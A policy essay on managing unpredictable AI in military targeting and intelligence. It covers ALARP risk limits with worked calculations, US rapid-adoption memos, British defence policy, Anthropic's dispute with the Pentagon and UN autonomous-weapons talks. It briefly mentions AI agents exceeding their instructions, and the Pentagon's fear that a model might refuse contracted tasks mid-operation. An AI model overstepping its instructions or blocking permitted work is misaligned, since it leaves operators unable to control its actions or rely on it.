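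Overseers can change all three quantities. They can raise *p* by themselves inspecting samples of an agency's flags or targets, raise *C* by punishing concealment, and lower *D* by treating prompt disclosure leniently. Inspections matter most for intelligence work, since few legislatures would impose a penalty 19 times as heavy as the original damage. But inspectors need access, and in May the Pentagon's inspector general reported that defence leaders had "withheld access" to tools that track how the department is carrying out its civilian-harm programme.

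The formula also wrongly treats the institution as one decision-maker. An official who hides a failure may have left before anyone discovers it, and successors then have to deal with the lost trust. Delaying the official account past an election or a budget vote can also benefit officials, even when everybody already knows about the failure. The Pentagon has not said whether it held back the Minab report for this reason. A legal deadline counted from the date of a strike, instead of from the day officials declare their inquiry complete, would make such delays harder.

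Disclosure may not restore trust quickly, so there is less reason to expect institutions to choose it unprompted. On 1 March an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at a command post in Kuwait. In mid-November the Army briefed at least three of the families on its inquiry, which concluded that "[e]very effort was made" to prevent deaths. According to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*, several relatives were frustrated by what they saw as a lack of accountability. Survivors had said before the briefings that the post was poorly protected and that US intelligence had shown it was on an Iranian target list. An inquiry that clears an institution of faults that witnesses have already described can leave people as distrustful as before.

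Mark Esper, defence secretary in Trump's first term, told Bloomberg that the military should acknowledge its mistakes and fix them. An agency could write that advice into its risk assessments by measuring reputational harm differently. It could replace a count of critical news stories with a count of failures that overseers learned about from someone other than the agency. The agency's record would then improve when staff reported mistakes promptly and worsen when someone discovered a mistake that staff had hidden.

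## How policy analysts frame the risk and propose to manage it

Rewarding staff for prompt reports helps only after something has gone wrong, and policy analysts disagree about what to do before that. Some treat unpredictability as a risk that institutions can measure and reduce, as they do with fires or plane crashes. Others think adopting AI too slowly is more dangerous than adopting it with some of its faults. Still others want to ban certain uses, however well the software performs in tests.

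### Rules for the whole team

Taddeo and colleagues want institutions to manage the risk. Their main proposals are to:

1. govern human-machine teams instead of AI systems alone;
2. agree on shared standards for the composition of these teams, including requirements for trustworthy AI;
3. certify AI systems against standards of predictability;
4. audit the teams;
5. take account of the predictability problem in the cost-benefit analyses and impact assessments behind any decision to use such a team;
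6. adapt ALARP, a rule from British safety law that requires people to keep a risk "as low as reasonably practicable".

A standard for team composition could limit how many outputs each reviewer handles in an hour and require at least one reviewer to use a source that the software does not. A separate source might have helped at Minab, where several people checked the school against the same outdated record. A certificate would have to name the software version and the test conditions, because good results in clear weather are not evidence of good performance in snow.

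If a team's reviewers accept about 20 percent of wrong outputs, auditors would have to plant roughly 250 known errors to measure that rate to within 5 percentage points. With one planted error in every 50 outputs, the team would have to review 12,500 outputs. At ten minutes per output, 20 reviewers would finish in about 13 working days. This audit is feasible, but the team would need to repeat it after a major software update or a large change of staff.

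The US National Security Commission on AI took a similar approach in 2021. It opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, arguing that properly designed and tested ones could comply with the law of war if a human commander or operator authorised their use. CSET's *Reducing the Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Military Decision Advantage* recommends defining the properties an AI system must have, limiting its use in decisions so as to preserve human judgement, and involving senior decision-makers in developing and testing the systems they will rely on. A minister who had watched a system fail in a test would be better able to question an assessment based on its output.

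The best argument for managing the risk is that societies already do this with dangerous technologies that sometimes fail. The operator of a nuclear power station, for example, has to show that the chance of an accident is small enough and that no reasonable precaution is missing, but doesn't have to show that an accident is impossible. The British test of what counts as reasonable is ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable").

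### What "as low as reasonably practicable" means

The test comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal case about a miner named Edwards, who died when an unsupported section of an underground roadway collapsed. The court had to decide whether his employer, the National Coal Board, should have made the section secure. Lord Justice Asquith held that an employer must compare the risk with the money, time and trouble needed to remove it, and may leave the risk in place only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 applied the phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable" to employers in general, and the employer must prove that a further precaution was not reasonably practicable.

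The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, divides risks into three regions. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) gives these guideline figures for one person's risk of death in a year:

| Region | Yearly risk of death | What the operator must do |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Reduce the risk or stop, save in exceptional circumstances |
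| Tolerable | Between those limits and 1 in a million | Reduce the risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Maintain the usual precautions |

In the tolerable region, the operator has to apply the gross disproportion test to each possible precaution. If *C* is the cost of the precaution, *B* the value of the harm it would prevent and *k* a number greater than 1, the operator may refuse it only if:

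C > k × B

An ordinary cost-benefit analysis sets *k* at 1, so it would reject a £1.5 million barrier that prevents £1 million of harm. With *k* at 3, the operator has to build the barrier. HSE sets no fixed value for *k*, but its guidance cites factors suggested at the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s. These were up to 3 for risks to workers, and from 2 for low risks to the public to 10 for high ones.

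Safety engineers often present the evidence for such a judgement in a safety case, a written argument that a system has reached a required level of safety. The University of York's *Pyramid of Predictability* describes the usual steps, which are to keep the system in a well-known environment, look for all the ways it could fail and add controls. Society then accepts the remaining risk, though an accident is a reason to examine the system again. If armies followed this practice, they would suspend approval of the targeting process after a strike on a school until someone had found the cause.

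Machine learning makes a safety case harder to write. A review for Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, found that its safety principles were strong but that the guidance on applying them would need interpretation for AI. Methods for validating and understanding these systems were still being developed. Taddeo and colleagues say that a framework based on keeping risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) would not be enough without further policy, guidance and training.

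### A second review of 1,000 targets

Suppose an army has a list of 1,000 targets, five of which are wrong. The existing reviewers will catch none of the five because they all rely on the database that contains the errors. Each wrong strike would kill ten civilians on average. The army could add a second review by people with new satellite images, who would spend ten minutes on each target and catch four of the five errors.

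The review would save 40 lives and take about 167 hours. If a reviewer's time costs £100 an hour, the review would cost less than £17,000, or about £420 per life saved. British government appraisals value preventing a death at roughly £2 million, so the army could not refuse the review on grounds of staff costs, even under an ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

Delay is a more serious problem. Ten reviewers would need about two working days, during which the enemy could move its missile launchers or fire them. The reviewers might also reject some legitimate targets. If they rejected 2 percent, the army would lose about 20 unless someone looked at them again.

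If the delay and the lost targets lead to 12 deaths on the army's own side, the review is still clearly worthwhile. If they lead to 60, ALARP gives an odd result. With *k* at 3, the army would have to carry out the review unless it led to more than 120 deaths, so it would accept 60 deaths to prevent 40. Favouring safety makes sense when the review costs money but is harder to defend when it also leads to deaths. An army may have reasons to give civilians extra weight, for example because soldiers accept dangers that civilians have not agreed to, but it would have to argue for that weight separately.

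Commanders can often avoid the choice by striking launchers first and reviewing buildings in the meantime, since a barracks will usually be in the same place two days later. Fixed sites such as air-defence radars are exceptions, because an air force may need to destroy them before it can safely do anything else.

HSE's three regions transfer less well to war. If 100,000 people live near the targets, 50 deaths from wrong strikes give each of them a risk of 1 in 2,000, five times HSE's limit for the public of 1 in 10,000. The second review would reduce the risk to that limit, not counting deaths from strikes on correct targets. Almost any bombing campaign would be unacceptable by peacetime standards. HSE's limit for the public also assumes that an activity benefits the society that bears the risk, as a power station does, but people who live beside an enemy base gain nothing when a foreign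 army destroys it.

ALARP suits domestic intelligence work better, because the citizens who might be wrongly flagged also benefit from the security the agency provides. But the usual harm there is surveillance or detention rather than death, so an agency would have to set its own limits.

### When nobody knows the probability

The calculation above depends on knowing that five targets in 1,000 are wrong. Taddeo and colleagues are concerned with systems whose failures nobody can fully foresee, so critics could fairly object that ALARP requires an error rate that is not known for these systems. A team could make up a low rate and use it to justify taking no further precautions.

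The army can get around part of this problem by working out how high the error rate would have to be for the review to be worthwhile. If the rate is *p*, the review saves 1,000 × *p* × 0.8 × 10 lives, or 8,000*p*. If it costs 12 lives, it is worthwhile when:

8,000p > 12, so p > 0.0015

Commanders therefore need to know only whether the rate is likely to exceed 1.5 wrong targets in 1,000. Under the 3/n rule for tests with no failures, they would need 2,000 checks without finding an error to show that the rate was lower and a full review unnecessary. Reviewing the whole list would take half as many checks.

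This works well for records because people can sample them. The estimates of ten deaths per wrong strike and of the reviewers' success rate are also uncertain, but commanders can repeat the calculation with higher and lower figures to see whether the answer changes. An upper bound on software failures is less reliable because it covers only the conditions in which someone tested the software.

Restricting where the software is used can make up for some of that weakness. A commander could accept automatic vehicle labels over open desert in clear weather, where testers have measured the error rate, and require people to identify every vehicle elsewhere. She could also limit the consequences of an unexpected failure by not using the software on targets near towns. With these limits the system does less, and an enemy who learns of them can move into the towns or wait for fog.

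Taddeo and colleagues also argue that the acceptable risk should fall as the impact of a decision rises, and that designers and users then owe a greater duty of care. An agency might tolerate one error in 100 from a program that drafts supply requests but demand fewer than one in 10,000 from a program that proposes buildings to bomb. To show that a program meets the second limit, testers would need about 30,000 independent trials without a failure. If nobody can run that many realistic trials, a strict risk limit effectively bans the program until someone finds better evidence.

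### The case for moving fast

The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, has the opposite priority. In an AI strategy memo of 9 January, Defense Secretary Hegseth wrote that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He wants soldiers to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying models. The memo lists testing and certification among the areas where "blockers" slow the department, and creates a board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. Hegseth has also said the department now treats barriers in testing as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

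There is a good argument for this. When a new system kills the wrong people, investigators may find out, but nobody investigates the deaths that a system could have prevented if it had arrived a year earlier. An approval process that considers only the deaths a system causes will therefore be too slow. Soldiers also meet conditions that testers never thought of. The strategy calls for feedback from operators within days, which could reveal a fault sooner than a long trial under unrealistic conditions.

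The argument is strongest for defences against drones like the one that killed six American soldiers in Kuwait in March. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes an order of 28 September that directs commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a counter-drone system. Legal reviews should take no more than ten days once reviewers have the information they need. Officials are to grant interim, conditional or time-limited approvals where tests indicate a low or manageable risk, while the remaining paperwork continues. The order still manages risk, but it includes the risk of delay, which reviewers may overlook. A conditional approval is also one form of narrower use.

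Whether testing is worth a delay depends partly on how long the tested version will stay in service. Suppose a new system would save two lives a month and cause one death, and three months of testing would halve the deaths it causes. Fielding it at once would save a net one life a month, so the delay loses three lives. After testing, the system saves a net 1.5 lives a month, half a life more than the untested version, so it takes six months of use to make up for the delay. If a new model replaces it after one month, testing loses more lives than it saves unless its lessons also apply to the replacement.

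Rapid replacement therefore weakens the case for testing each version thoroughly, and also makes such testing harder. Showing within 30 days that a model fails less than once in 1,000 uses would take about 3,000 trials without a failure, or 100 a day. A computer can run those trials quickly, but people need much longer to find 3,000 different, correctly labeled examples and to test how well analysts catch the new model's mistakes.

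The strategy also assumes that the armed forces will learn quickly from failure. It tells officials to measure speed of deployment, how much people use the systems and "mission impact". None of these necessarily includes an error rate, and the number of users can rise while mistakes go unrecorded. After the strike on Minab, only a few officers could see what investigators had learned from interviews. If the armed forces deploy systems quickly but keep such findings from their own commanders, they take on the strategy's risks without getting its main benefit.

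### American rules in late 2026

On 5 June, President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum that made speed the general policy for national security AI. It replaced the Biden administration's NSM-25. *Speed Over Caution* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes the change as a shift from prioritizing cautious governance to prioritizing rapid adoption.

The new memorandum still sets safety requirements. According to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI*, AI systems must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and agencies must test them for security and reliability. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) adds that the systems must preserve clear lines of accountability. EPIC, a privacy group, says in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum only "pays lip service" to civil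 liberties. How well agencies can predict team failures depends largely on whether they test the software alone or with its users. The published requirements refer to AI systems, so an agency could satisfy them without measuring how many of the software's errors its analysts accept.

A separate Pentagon rule, Directive 3000.09, covers autonomous weapons. The 2012 version required "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the Biden administration's 2023 version kept that requirement, Associated Press' *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports. The directive also requires realistic testing, and senior officials must approve many of these weapons before the Pentagon develops and fields them. NSPM-11 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has done so.

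The update may change which systems the directive covers. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, warns that people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The directive does not apply to Maven as officials describe it, because a person selects each target, but it could apply if software began to select targets under human supervision.

The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report. The doctrine anticipates systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says that future wars may require completely autonomous systems. It acknowledges that such systems raise serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but doesn't supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg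 that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

Hegseth halved the staff of the Pentagon's operational testing office, so fewer independent testers can now check such claims. New bodies will test some of the new weapons. On 30 September he created Project Agincourt, which is to prepare a separate command for autonomous warfare by October 2027. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, one office will handle technology development and early testing, and a task force will handle operational testing, training and deployment. A Senate bill would also give a new robotics command its own authority over operational tests.

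Testers can make their trials more realistic by working closely with the people who will use the weapons. But a task force responsible for getting weapons into service has a reason to approve them, so the Pentagon would still need testers who gain nothing from a favourable result.

### British rules

Britain's Ministry of Defence issued *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, a directive known as JSP 936, in November 2024. It turns five principles from 2022 into duties for the people who develop, buy and use military AI. The principles are human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, the mitigation of bias and harm, and reliability. Parts of the ministry must appoint senior officers responsible for applying them.

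The principles suit a policy for teams because they cover what users understand as well as how reliably the software works. But JSP 936 is internal policy, so the ministry largely judges its own compliance, and agencies outside the ministry, such as GCHQ, are not bound by it. The exemptions in European law leave much the same gap.

### Fixed limits and time to decide

People who want fixed limits distrust calculations made under pressure. A commander who wants to strike today also estimates the harm from waiting, and she can usually find figures that favour the strike. A rule that forbids a particular use leaves her less room to do this. Outsiders can also check more easily whether a person approved an attack than whether someone estimated a probability honestly. But a fixed rule still applies in cases where breaking it would save lives.

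One possible limit is a minimum time for a person to consider each target. At the Iran campaign's average of about 340 targets a day, ten minutes per target would take about 57 hours of work, which eight reviewers could cover in eight-hour shifts. The first day's 1,000 targets would have needed 21 reviewers. A ten-minute rule would therefore not have prevented a campaign of that size, but it might have required more reviewers than a small targeting cell has.

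A minimum review time would need exceptions. A ship's crew has only seconds to stop an incoming missile, so the rule could reasonably apply to planned attacks but not to defences like the Phalanx gun. An analyst could also comply without improving the review, by spending ten minutes looking at the same wrong database entry, or by approving the target in 20 seconds and waiting for the clock. The rule is useful only if the analyst also has independent information to check the target against.

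### The dispute over Anthropic's limits

Companies can set limits too, and the main test has been Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. According to the company's account in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy for governments. That September, the Pentagon asked permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

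Anthropic's chief executive explained the refusal in February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical for national defence, but objected that today's most advanced AI systems "are simply not reliable enough" to power them and that proper guardrails do not yet exist. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to improve reliability, but that the Pentagon had not accepted. On this view, the limit on autonomous weapons could end if the technology improved. He objected to mass domestic surveillance on different grounds, as incompatible with democratic values.

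Amodei's statement contains no error rates. The general evidence supports his caution, since AI agents have exceeded their instructions and language models have given different advice when asked the same question twice. But that evidence doesn't measure how a current model would perform in a weapon designed to compensate for its weaknesses.

The Pentagon's main reply has been about authority. TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'* reports its argument that private companies should not dictate how the military conducts its operations. The Pentagon also has an argument about predictability, which is that a commander who relies on a model needs to know it won't refuse a task mid-operation because its maker has restricted it. NSPM-11 tells agencies to use contracts to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify a system they depend on.

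Both concerns are reasonable. The Pentagon wants to know that the software will do what commanders ask, while Anthropic doubts that it can do so safely when no person selects the target. Removing the company's restrictions would make refusals less likely but would not make the model better at telling a soldier from a farmer. Disclosing a weakness may protect a supplier from blame, but it does not necessarily entitle the supplier to decide how the military responds.

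In August a federal judge in California found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, and struck down one of the Pentagon's two designations of the company as a supply-chain risk. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other, which rests on a different statute. The majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing tasks the contract allowed, according to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The judges saw no reason to doubt the company's good intentions but considered its motives irrelevant.

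Anthropic asked the court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). A rehearing could change the company's position as a supplier, but the judges would not have to decide whether current models are reliable enough for autonomous weapons.

### The weapons talks in Geneva

International limits would apply whichever company supplied the software. States have discussed such limits for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a new rule.

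The convention's Seventh Review Conference ended early on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Governments instead gave a group of experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries had wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan.

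Before the conference, the experts had reached consensus on elements of a possible instrument but not on its legal status, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of armed conflict, wants a binding ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people directly, and restrictions on the rest.

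A ban on "unpredictable" weapons would need to specify how unpredictable a weapon must be, because nobody can foresee the individual failures of any weapon, even ordinary artillery, and there are almost no weapons about which nothing is known. In 2021 the Red Cross proposed prohibiting weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. States could make "sufficiently" more precise by requiring evidence of how often and in what ways a weapon fails under the conditions in which they intend to use it.

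The talks concern weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. A system such as Maven doesn't fit that description as long as a person approves each strike. Unless the new instrument specifies what approval must involve, a state could avoid its limits by giving an officer 20 seconds to accept each target the software proposes.
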